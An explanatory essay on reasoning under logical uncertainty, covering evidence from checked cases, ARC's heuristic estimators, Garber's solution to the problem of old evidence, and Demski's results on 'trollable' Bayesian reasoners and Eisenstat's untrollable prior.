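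The value of checked cases therefore depends heavily on where we should expect an exception to appear. For Goldbach's conjecture, the number of ways to write an even number n as a sum of two primes grows with n, so exceptions are most likely among small numbers, and checking those is very informative. Even Baker (2007) accepted this, but he counted it as separate evidence rather than as support from the cases themselves. In practice, the two are hard to separate.

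The way mathematicians work also suggests that they treat such evidence as real. Pólya wrote in 1954 that checking particular cases gives people the confidence they need to attempt a difficult proof. James Franklin argued in 1987 that anyone can produce conjectures, and that a mathematician who chooses which ones to work on must think the evidence favours some over others. Baker quotes both in support of his new view. If mathematicians were only following hunches, as a sceptic might say, it would be odd for them to spend so much effort checking cases first.

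For some questions, evidence of this kind may be all we can get. In about a century of use, nobody has derived a contradiction from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and some philosophers take this as evidence that ZFC is consistent. If it is, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that its consistency can't be proved from its own axioms. A version of Baker's worry that we have only checked small numbers applies here, because the proofs people have written are all short compared with most possible proofs. Paseau, however, is not convinced that the length of a proof matters in the way that the size of a number does.

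### What would a heuristic estimator do?

Heuristic arguments have no agreed rules, unlike proofs in formal logic. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to find some in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes to use heuristic arguments to predict how neural networks behave. They start by presuming that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't. Terence Tao had proposed essentially the same principle in 2012, in a heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture in number theory.

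A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that would apply this principle. It takes an expression for a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess at its value. The arguments don't have to be proofs, and a new one can raise or lower the estimate. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of reasoning from experiments such as running simulations. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors become well calibrated through long experience with other questions, whereas a heuristic estimator should get its answer from the arguments it is given.

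If the estimator is given only how common primes are, it should estimate that there are about 2,600 ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes. But if p is odd, then 1,000,000 − p is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of that size. Given this fact, the estimator should double its estimate to about 5,200. A direct count gives 5,402, though the match is partly luck, because several further corrections nearly cancel out. For 1,000,001, one of the two primes would have to be even, and therefore 2, which reduces the estimate from 2,600 to well below 1. The other would have to be 999,999, which is divisible by 3, so the estimate falls to 0.

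Neyman's thesis focuses on two of the several requirements that researchers have proposed for estimators. Linearity requires the estimate for a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs requires that an estimator with a proof that a quantity is at least 0 never return a negative number. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that 2,600 was probably too low, it should have returned a higher number.

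These properties can conflict with accepting the estimate from each argument. Suppose that three functions A, B and C always output 1 or −1, and that three separate arguments suggest an average of −0.9 for each of the products AB, BC and CA. Each estimate is possible by itself, since two functions can disagree on 95% of inputs. But (A + B + C)² = 3 + 2(AB + BC + CA), so linearity gives this square an estimated average of 3 − 5.4 = −2.4, and a one-line proof shows that squares can't be negative. An estimator that is linear and respects that proof must change at least one of the three estimates, and neither property determines which.

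The main problem Christiano and colleagues left open is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. This difficulty is serious because, if an estimator responds to every argument, someone could mislead it by presenting only the arguments that push in one direction.

### Coincidences that need a reason

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme relies on the hope that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, some further argument would correct it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

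Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Odd primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to slightly outnumber those that leave 1. The rough explanation is that primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave 3.

A mathematical statement that was likely to be true anyway doesn't need a deeper reason to be true. The physicist Freeman Dyson believed, but thought nobody could prove, that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. This is easy to check for powers of 2 below a billion, and if the digits of larger ones are effectively random, the chance of an exception among them is less than one in a billion. Dyson thought the statement was true just because the odds favoured it, and that no proof existed because there was no deeper reason to find.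 One of Armstrong's readers doubted that such a reason could be ruled out, since our failure to see a pattern in the digits doesn't show that there isn't one.

In 2025 ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. Suppose that a circuit on 3n bits never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is therefore about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, we would expect a random circuit to produce about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance that it produces none is about 10^(−445).

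Some circuits have this property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns zeros at the end into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has a reason that can be written down briefly and checked quickly. More exactly, there should be an efficient program that reads a circuit and a short hint. Every circuit with the property must have a hint that makes the program accept it, and for 99% of random circuits, no hint may make the program accept.

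A hint doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. A hint that points this out raises the estimated chance that the circuit has the property from e^(−2^n) to about 1/e, or 37%. The program has to accept such a circuit, so it will sometimes be wrong.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC believes the 99% version but suspects that it can't be proved from ZFC. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a reason relevant to the original idea, ARC says it might give up on explaining neural networks in this way. The informal principle is harder to refute, because somebody can always claim that the explanation is still to be found.

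Another problem is deciding which coincidences are outrageous, since anyone who looks at enough patterns will find a few unlikely ones. ARC's Jacob Hilton proposes to judge this by how many bits it takes to state the pattern. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by chance. Only clearly more than ten would call for an explanation.

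### Estimating without generalising from samples

*Competing with sampling*, later work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also from 2025, returns to the dispute about checked cases. It considers a function on n-bit inputs whose average output should be 0 according to a simple heuristic argument. Suppose an estimator evaluates the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. ARC thinks the estimator should return 100/2^n, which counts the hundred known outputs but keeps the estimate of 0 for the others, because the estimator has been given no reason to treat the known outputs as evidence about the rest.

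This is close to what Baker argued in 2007, but ARC goes further by applying the rule even to inputs picked at random, where size bias is not a problem. The Alignment Research Center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, compares ARC's method with sampling, using an example from Pólya's subject. Give each number up to 2^30 a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose we test 1,000 of these numbers, and 480 score +1 and 520 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of −0.04. In ARC's method, we assume that the untested numbers average 0, so the estimate is −40/2^30, or about −0.00000004. The true average is very close to 0, so ARC's method is more accurate here.

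It would do much worse if the untested numbers did lean one way. ARC argues that there must then be a structural reason, and that an estimator given that reason would do at least as well as sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Such a method would be useful because a neural network might behave disastrously on inputs so rare that no sample would include one.

For simple networks with random weights, ARC reports an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator would need as an input. ARC acknowledges in its overview that it has no clear definition of the kind of estimator it wants, and that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it. It adds that continued failure to find good examples would be "a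 huge red flag".

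## Can learning that a theory entails a known fact confirm the theory?

Calculations can also seem to support theories about the physical world. In November 1915 Albert Einstein worked out what general relativity, his new theory of gravity, implies about Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion, its closest point to the sun, slowly moves around the sun, and it moves about 43 arcseconds per century further than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). General relativity accounts for the difference. Astronomers had known about this anomaly for more than half a century, so Einstein had observed nothing new, but his calculation still impressed physicists. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes a book by the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who write that most physicists think the result gave the theory substantial support, perhaps more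 than the eclipse observations of 1919 did.

### Glymour's problem

Glymour (1980) argued in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that conditioning can't account for this. Let T be general relativity and E the anomaly. Physicists in 1915 already gave E a probability of 1, and conditioning on a certainty doesn't change any credence. Evidence with probability 1 is just as probable if a theory is false as if it is true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A little doubt about E barely helps. If T entails E by logic and mathematics and p(E) is 0.99, conditioning on E raises a credence of 0.3 in T only to 0.3 / 0.99, or about 0.303.

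The natural reply is to use the credence that physicists would have had in E if they hadn't known it. This works for someone who has seen a coin land heads twice and tails once, who can test whether it is fair by using the probability of that result before the tosses. But Glymour argues that no such earlier time exists for Mercury's anomaly. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series after its first terms without proving that it converges, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912, Eric Doolittle finally got nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a safer method. Confidence in the anomaly grew gradually, and it is unclear which year to go back to. The "old evidence" was also partly mathematical, since the anomaly is a gap between an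 observed orbit and a calculated one.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber accepts the counterfactual reply for one version of the problem. Physicists today have already taken Mercury into account, so when we say that E still supports general relativity, we may mean that E would have raised their credence in the theory if they hadn't already known it. But the credences of an imaginary physicist who had never heard of the anomaly don't explain why Einstein's own confidence rose in 1915.

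### Garber's answer

According to Garber, Einstein learned something new, that T entails E. A logically omniscient physicist could not have learned this, because her initial credence in T would already have reflected Mercury's orbit. Garber finds it absurd to count anything less than logical omniscience as irrational. He thinks it is no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

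His answer does not cover theories built to fit the evidence. A physicist who builds E into a theory learns nothing from finding that the theory entails E. *Problem of Old Evidence* gives the example of the imaginary Dr. Bad, who builds his theory of gravity this way. One way to rule out such theories is to count only predictions made in advance, but then Mercury's orbit wouldn't count as evidence for Einstein's theory either. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, relies instead on priors that favour theories with short descriptions, because a short theory has no room for built-in facts about Mercury.

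To represent what Einstein learned, Garber gives up on a single ideal language that could state every hypothesis. He compares his approach to a hand-held calculator, into which we enter only the sentences that matter for the problem. For Mercury these are T, E and "T entails E" (L). Garber treats all three as atomic, ignoring any structure they have. The possible states of the world are then the eight ways of making the three sentences true or false, including those that mathematics rules out. L is false in four of them, so a physicist can be unsure of L without violating the axioms of probability.

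So far L could mean anything, so Garber adds a constraint. Anyone who is sure of both T and L must be sure of E:

p(E given T and L) = 1, provided that p(T and L) is above 0.

He proves that a reasoner can meet this constraint and still be unsure of nearly every entailment, even in a language with infinitely many atomic sentences. The constraint also has sensible consequences. For example, a reasoner who is certain that a theory entails two incompatible things must be certain that the theory is false.

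Suppose now that a physicist is certain of E and has a credence of 0.3 in T, but hasn't done the calculation. She gives L a probability of 0.6 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. This gives her the following credences:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| T is false | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

Her credence in L is 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32. When she finds that T entails E, she rules out the right-hand column, and her credence in T rises to 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. If she had found that T does not entail E, her credence in T would have fallen to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 0.18.

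Garber also considered a different rule, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good, under which anyone who learns L sets p(E given T) to 1 and then restores coherence. In the Mercury case, the rule changes nothing because p(E given T) was already 1.

### Does it explain the confirmation or only permit it?

Whether the discovery raises or lowers the physicist's credence in T depends on the 0.6 and the 0.2. If we swap them, it lowers her credence from 0.3 to 0.125, and if we make them equal, her credence stays at 0.3. Garber proves that infinitely many credence functions meet his constraint and make T more probable given L. He adds that the same method produces functions that make T less probable or leave its probability unchanged. So he has shown that a Bayesian may become more confident in the theory, but not that she should.

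Learning L raises the credence in T exactly when L is more probable if T is true than if it is false. It is not obvious why it would be, since general relativity has the same mathematical consequences whether or not it is true. The best answer is probably that a true theory of gravity should account for Mercury's orbit, unless something else disturbs the planet, whereas a false theory would get it right only by luck. But this doesn't apply to every theory and every known fact. For example, a true hypothesis in biology is no more likely than a false one to entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Garber gives this example and admits that he couldn't find an illuminating description of the cases where the condition holds.

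Garber's constraint also doesn't ensure that L means "T entails E". In the case he set out to explain, p(E) = 1, so p(E given T and L) = 1 whatever L means, and "it rained in Berlin" would satisfy the constraint as well as "T entails E" does. Even when E is uncertain, Garber notes that we could read "A entails B" as "A and B" and still satisfy the constraint.

Garber's existing constraint lets a reasoner be certain that A entails B and that B entails C while doubting that A entails C. He could add constraints to rule this out, but he warns that each addition brings the reasoner closer to logical omniscience. Even his basic version requires her to recognise every tautology of the small language, and with 40 atomic sentences a full truth table has about a trillion rows.

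A defender of Garber can reply that the physicist knows what L and T mean, even though the formalism doesn't record either meaning. This seems right, but then the reason L supports T must also come from outside the formalism. Glymour's response was similar. He agreed that the discovery of a logical connection is what matters, but he thought philosophers should ask which kinds of connection make evidence relevant, and he called degrees of belief "at best, epiphenomenal".

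### The repairs of 2015 and the replies

Richard Jeffrey and John Earman looked for conditions under which learning L must raise the credence in T. Jeffrey's conditions imply that the credence in T is at most 1/2 before L is learned, which is hard to justify.

*A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson 2015) replaces entailment with the looser idea that a theory adequately explains the evidence, and also considers the theory's best competitor. Hartmann and Fitelson assume that the physicist would be more confident in T if T alone explained the anomaly than if only the competitor did or neither did. If both explained it, she would be more confident in T than if only the competitor did, and at least as confident as if neither did. Given these assumptions, learning that T explains the anomaly makes her more confident in T, however likely she thinks it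 is that the competitor explains it too. The assumptions suit Einstein's case, where the main competitor was Newton's theory with some unseen matter near the sun. But they come close to assuming the conclusion, since each says that she would be at least as confident in T in a case where T explains the anomaly as in a case where it doesn't.

In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Sprenger (2015) considers the credences of a scientist who doesn't know E. He assumes that the scientist would be certain of E given T and L, and that if T is false, E is equally likely whether or not T entails it. A third, more technical condition holds whenever L is equally probable whether T is true or false, as long as T without L would leave some doubt about E. So Sprenger doesn't need the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 that Garber couldn't explain.

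Suppose this scientist has a credence of 0.3 in T and 0.5 in L, and regards them as independent. She gives E a probability of 0.1 unless T is true and entails it. Learning E would raise her credence in T to about 0.70, and learning L as well would raise it to about 0.81.

This explains much better why L should matter, but it brings back the counterfactual credences that Glymour criticised. If we change the 0.1 to 0.99, so that the scientist is nearly as sure of the anomaly as Einstein was, learning L raises her credence in T only from 0.301 to 0.302. As her credence in E approaches 1, Sprenger's third condition becomes Garber's unexplained condition that L be more probable if T is true. Sprenger and Hartmann later replied that they want to know whether the discovery should support the theory for scientists in general, rather than why it convinced its discoverer, which is a reasonable question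 but a different one from Garber's.

Philosophers still disagree about this approach. Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019), accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but finds both 2015 versions either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no solution of this type can work and that ordinary Bayesianism never needed one. He had long held that we should remove E from our background knowledge before judging how much it supports a theory.

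In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) suggest that known evidence confirms a theory when we become more confident that the theory is the only way to account for it. This would fit a physicist who had seen several Newtonian explanations of Mercury's orbit fail. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher (2021) appeals to the idea that a person's beliefs are divided into separate fragments.

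### Dropping the demand for omniscience

Garber keeps the probability axioms and changes the language to which they apply. Others have changed what the axioms require of a person, as Hacking did in 1967 by defining possibility relative to what somebody knows. A person may know A, know that A implies B, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know B because she has never put the two together. Until she does, B may be false as far as she knows, and she can reasonably bet on that. Deriving B rules out that possibility for her, as an observation would. Garber describes his solution as very much in the spirit of Hacking's, but he objects that making coherence depend on a person's logical knowledge gives up much of the useful mathematics and brings the disputed concept of knowledge into the theory.

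Haim Gaifman (2004) ties credences to limited resources. A reasoner considers a finite set of sentences, and her credences have to respect only the deductions she can carry out within that set. Suppose A entails C, but every derivation of C from A goes through B. If her set does not include B, she may treat A and C as unrelated. With more effort, she can enlarge the set and may then have to revise her credences. This makes the demands on her more realistic, although much depends on how she chooses the sentences.

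Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) concede that a person who is unsure of a logical fact is incoherent, and they measure how incoherent she is by comparing the loss a bookie can guarantee with the size of the stakes. For example, if the 10,000th decimal of pi is even, a person with a credence of 0.5 that it is odd can lose $50 on every $100 ticket, and a person with a credence of 0.9 can lose $90. Both are equally incoherent under the standard theory, but the first is closer to coherence on this measure. We can therefore say that thinking has improved someone's credences even before she has worked out the answer.

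They also show that conditioning can reduce incoherence. Suppose somebody scatters random points over a square and counts how many fall inside the largest circle that fits in it. The expected share is pi/4, so the count is evidence about pi, and she can condition on it if she knows how likely each count is for each candidate value of pi. It is less clear how she would apply this to a proof. She would need to say how likely she is to find a certain argument if a conjecture is true, and how likely if it is false. Garber left much the same gap.

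### The paradox of ignorance

If reasoners learn from logical facts by being surprised, a better reasoner should learn less, because fewer facts surprise it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind heuristic estimators, has called this puzzle the "paradox of ignorance". *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, a LessWrong discussion, describes it with two agents who want to know whether every number has some property. Either agent can check a given number. The weak agent can't predict the results, so each success supports the generalisation. The strong agent can work out without checking that the small numbers have the property. Because it is already certain of those results, they can't change its credence in the generalisation, and it has to check larger numbers, which takes more work.

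Suppose both agents start with a credence of 0.5 in the generalisation, and that if it is false, each check has an independent 50% chance of success. After three successes, the weak agent's credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/8), or 8/9. The strong agent foresaw all three, so its credence is still 0.5, which is less accurate than the weak agent's if the generalisation is true, even though the strong agent knew more.

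One response is that the strong agent should never have started with a credence of 0.5. If we had created it by teaching the weak agent the three results, it would already be at 8/9. For it to start at 0.5 instead, we have to suppose that it sees a weaker connection between the three cases and the generalisation, so by its own standards it has nothing to learn from them. The participant who makes this point is not persuaded by it in the end. The response explains why the strong agent is at 0.5, but the example still suggests that more accurate credences at the start can lead to less accurate ones later.

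Another participant, Alexander, thinks the strong agent is right to be less confident, because it knows other reasons why the small numbers have the property and so doesn't need the generalisation to explain them. This is convincing if a single reason covers all the small numbers but doesn't extend to larger ones. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, and number theorists have an explanation that applies to exactly that range. At n = 40 the formula gives 41². But if each small number has its own unrelated reason, the pattern starts to look like a coincidence, and the other participant thinks the agent's credence should then go up. The strong agent's "reasons" may also be just the calculations, in which case they don't replace the generalisation as an explanation.

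Alexander proposes measuring each fact's contribution by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages the contribution over every order in which the agent could learn the facts. Suppose some reason C guarantees that the number 1 has the property, and C is equally likely whether or not the generalisation is true. Checking the number 1 first raises the credence in the generalisation from 1/2 to 2/3, and learning C then brings it back to 1/2. In the opposite order, neither fact changes the credence. So the check has a Shapley value of 1/12 and C has one of −1/12. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the values always add up to the total change in credence, which is 0 in this case. They give the strong agent no reason to change its credence. To calculate them, the agent also has to know what its credence would have been without each result, so Glymour's doubts about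 counterfactual credences apply here too.

Whether a logical discovery counts as evidence therefore depends on what the reasoner had already worked out. Einstein could learn from the perihelion calculation because he didn't know its result when he proposed the theory. A reasoner that foresees such results has to account for them when it first assigns a credence to a new theory or conjecture. Conditioning can't determine how much weight they deserve, because that credence is assigned before any update. A weaker reasoner can at least learn from the cases one at a time, although its conclusions may then depend on who chooses the cases.

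## What goes wrong when an agent updates by Bayes' rule on each theorem it is shown?

Garber allowed for uncertainty about mathematics by adding sentences such as "T entails E" to a small language. A more direct approach is to distribute credence over complete mathematical theories, each of which settles every sentence of a formal language. An agent with such a prior could condition on each newly proved theorem as it would on any other evidence.

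### Priors over complete theories

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski builds theories out of random sentences. A process keeps generating sentences of first-order logic forever, discarding any that contradict the ones already chosen. First-order logic is a standard formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "for all" and so on. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it turns up somewhere in the sequence. Short sentences tend to come up early, so simple theories get more probability. In a version that Jeremy Hahn describes in workshop notes, each extra unit of length halves a sentence's chance of being drawn next.

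Demski proves that this prior obeys the rules of probability. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so the process eventually draws it and never rejects it, which gives it probability 1. If A implies B, any sequence that contains A will eventually contain B too, so B is at least as probable as A. After conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic, an agent with this prior is certain of every theorem and unsure only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

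Nobody can run this process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a new sentence contradicts the old ones. That would require what *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* calls a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program halts. But Demski shows how to approximate the probability of A. A program draws random sentences until it gets A or not-A. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the new sentence if it finds one. It records whether it ended with A or not-A, then starts over with a longer time limit. The share of runs that end with A approaches the true probability, because a long enough search finds any contradiction, but the program can never determine how close that share is.

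In 2013 Marcus Hutter and three colleagues built a prior from models instead. A model of a sentence is a structure in which the sentence is true. They list every sentence that has a suitable model and pick one such model for each. The first model gets probability 1/2, the second 1/6 and the i-th 1/(i(i + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total for all the chosen models in which it is true. Roughly, a model is suitable if, whenever a general claim is false in it, the language can name an exception. For arithmetic, this excludes structures in which 0, 1, 2 and so on all have some property but an extra, nameless "number" lacks it.

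This prior guarantees that an agent can learn generalisations. After n black ravens, the credence in "all ravens are black" is p(all are black) / p(the first n are black), and the denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows. For example, if the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.21, the credence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then to about 0.95. Demski acknowledges that his own prior lacks this property. His prior includes theories in which every named case holds but the generalisation is false.

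For mathematics, the guarantee requires a prior that no program could compute. Without nameless numbers, the axioms of arithmetic leave only one possible answer to each question about whole numbers. After conditioning on the axioms, the agent is therefore certain of every arithmetical truth, including those that nobody can prove from them. It would have a credence of 0 or 1 in Goldbach's conjecture before anyone checked a case.

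In their exact form, then, both priors require logical omniscience. An agent can learn from a proof only if it has missed some contradictions. Demski's approximation misses those that take too long to find, and it treats a theorem like any other open question until it finds a proof. A simpler option is to check only for propositional consistency, which means looking for contradictions that a truth table would reveal. An agent that does this will notice that "A and B" contradicts "not-A", but if it takes a clever argument to show that B implies not-A, the agent may accept both A and B until it sees the argument. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) relaxes the rules further, with a prior that allows Bayesian updating but may give logically equivalent statements different probabilities.

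### Raising and lowering a credence with true theorems

Suppose an agent of this weaker kind has a credence of 1/2 in each of A and B and regards them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Someone shows it a proof that A implies B. This rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the three remaining cases, so the agent's credence in A falls to 1/3.

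Next, the agent sees a proof that not-A implies C, where C is a new sentence with a probability of 1/2, independent of the others. This rules out half of the remaining probability of not-A and none of the probability of A, so the odds on A go from 1:2 to 1:1 and the agent's credence in A returns to 1/2. A proof that not-A implies D, another such sentence, raises it to 2/3. Ten proofs of the form "A implies B" would lower a credence of 1/2 to 1/1,025, and twenty of the form "not-A implies C" would then raise it to 1,024/1,025.

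Each of these updates looks sensible on its own. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares them to learning that the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who finds that result hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

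But suppose B is a theorem. Then "A implies B" is provable whether or not A is true, so it gives no information about A. If the agent had seen a proof of B instead, its credence in A would have stayed at 1/2, since it regards the two as independent. If it sees a proof of B later, its credence in A goes from 1/3 back to 1/2. So the agent is misled only until it learns B, but the person choosing the proofs can keep misleading it if they can always find another theorem it doesn't know.

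### Why there is always another theorem

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that such a person, whom Demski calls a troll, can manipulate a very wide class of agents without ever lying to them. A simple version of the result, mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, has three assumptions:

- A program can compute the agent's credences.
- The credences respect propositional logic.
- The agent gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, a credence of 0.

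For any sentence x whose credence is strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can then choose theorems that bring the agent's credence in x as close to 0 or 1 as the troll likes.

The troll needs a theorem t for which p(t given x) is at most 1/2. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Conditioning on "x implies t" eliminates only the cases where x is true and t is false, which hold at least half of x's probability. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half. The troll can raise them by doing the same to not-x. The updated credences still meet all three assumptions, so the troll can repeat this as often as it likes.

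A suitable t always exists because the agent's credences can't separate theorems from sentences that the axioms refute. Suppose every theorem had a credence above 1/2 given x. Every refutable sentence would then have a credence below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing the agent's credences, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

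Self-reference shows this more concretely. With Gödel's methods, one can write an arithmetical sentence t that amounts to "the agent's credence in t, given x, is at most 1/2". A finite calculation settles whether t is true, and one can turn that calculation into a proof of t or not-t from the axioms. If t is true, then t is a theorem with credence at most 1/2 given x. If t is false, then the agent's credence in t given x is above 1/2, so not-t is a theorem with credence below 1/2. Either way, the troll has a theorem it can show the agent whose credence given x is at most 1/2, as it needs.

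If the axioms neither prove nor refute x, the troll can move the agent's credence in x up and down forever. The method works equally well on sentences that somebody will eventually prove. The agent can be almost certain that such a sentence is false until it sees the proof, so the problem matters even if beliefs about undecidable sentences hardly do.

Demski's main theorem covers agents that condition on "t is provable" rather than on t. He wanted an agent to respond to a proof in the way it would have endorsed before seeing the proof, and he required its credences to fit GLS, a logic of provability in which everything provable is true. The conditions under which a troll can manipulate a sentence are slightly different here, but whatever sequence of proofs the agent is going to see, a troll can still insert extra theorems so that some of its credences never settle. Demski later called GLS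 a "highly questionable" model of bounded rationality in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. Rejecting GLS would not solve the problem for ordinary conditioning, because Garrabrant's version of the result doesn't use it.

### Conditioning on having seen the proof

People who choose what evidence to show can mislead others about empirical matters too. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3. He knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. He therefore had a 1/2 chance of opening door 3 if the prize is behind door 1, and was certain to open it if the prize is behind door 2. She should condition on his having opened door 3, which gives door 2 a probability of 2/3. If she conditions only on "the prize is not behind door 3", she will give doors 1 and 2 a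 probability of 1/2 each.

Yudkowsky has a similar example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, about a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. By law he can say only true things, but he can leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who raises her credence after each remark like this, and never considers what he left out, will probably pay too much.

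The same correction works for theorems if the agent knows how its source picks them. Suppose a source takes a random sentence B, unrelated to A, and announces "A implies B" whenever that is true. The announcement is certain if A is false and has a probability of 1/2 if A is true, so the agent's credence in A should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, as before. Now suppose a different source makes the same announcement, but only when B is true. The announcement then has a probability of 1/2 whether or not A is true, so the agent's credence should stay at 1/2.

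Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the troll succeeds because the agent ignores where the proofs it is shown come from. An agent that expected a stream of proofs against x wouldn't update on them unless they were surprisingly good. Demski hadn't found a good way to model this. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, he sketches an argument that predicting the troll accurately isn't enough if the agent still conditions only on the theorems.

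A troll can drive the odds that an agent with a computable prior gives to a sentence x toward 0 by showing it proofs, even if the agent is nearly certain of each theorem in advance. The hope had been that such an agent would hardly change its credences. The troll goes through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in some simple order, y1, y2, y3 and so on, and each time proves "x implies y". Each proof multiplies the odds on x by the agent's credence in that conditional, given x and the earlier proofs. To keep the odds from falling to 0, these credences have to approach 1 so fast that their product stays above 0. This product is the agent's credence, given x, that every theorem is true. The agent would therefore have to give positive probability to a set of complete theories that contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and no computable prior can do that.

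This troll doesn't need to know anything about the agent or search for especially damaging theorems, and it may have far less computing power than the agent. An agent would be safe from the troll if it proved each theorem before the troll got to it, without letting the troll influence the order in which it looked for proofs, but the order of its own search might then mislead it.

### Eisenstat's prior

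Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that no troll can manipulate in this way. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes it. The prior uses the random sequence of sentences from Demski's 2012 prior, but checks only for propositional consistency. Eisenstat's new idea was to interpret the sequence as the order in which the agent will see the sentences proved. When somebody proves S, the agent conditions on S being the next sentence in the sequence, not merely on S being true.

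This is the Monty Hall correction for an agent that assumes the host draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution μ and skips any that contradict what he has already announced. The distribution gives every sentence a nonzero probability.

Suppose sentences are drawn from μ, which gives equal probability to A, ten other sentences B1 to B10 and the negations of all eleven, and a tiny probability to each of the ten conditionals "A implies B1" to "A implies B10". A troll proves the ten conditionals. If the agent conditions on their truth, its credence in A falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,025. If it instead conditions on their being the first ten sentences it has seen, its credence falls only to about 1/11. In that case it expects later sentences to be drawn at random, so A is equally likely to be settled first, second or in any other position among the eleven. If A comes first, its chance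 of being true is 1/2. If A comes second, the chance is 1/4, because A can be true only if the B before it was true too. The chance halves again with each later position, and the average over all eleven is about 1/11.

More generally, whichever proofs the agent is shown, its credence in x can't fall below μ(x) while x is undecided, because the next sentence might be x. Similarly, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not-x), because the next sentence might be not-x.

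The credences also converge. Suppose no proof ever settles a sentence x with μ(x) = 0.001. Since μ adds up to 1 over all sentences, some finite set that includes x accounts for all but 0.00001 of the total. At each draw, x is at least 100 times as likely to come up as all the sentences outside the set combined, so the agent is about 99% sure that x will be settled before any outside sentence appears. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some finite time the proofs will have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, a new theorem can affect the credence in x only through sentences outside the set, so it can move that credence by no more than about one percentage point. Choosing a larger set makes this limit as small as we like.

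This argument doesn't depend on the order of the proofs. Two agents who eventually see the same theorems, in whatever order, end up with the same credences. If they see every theorem of Peano arithmetic, their credences approach a coherent distribution over complete theories that include those theorems.

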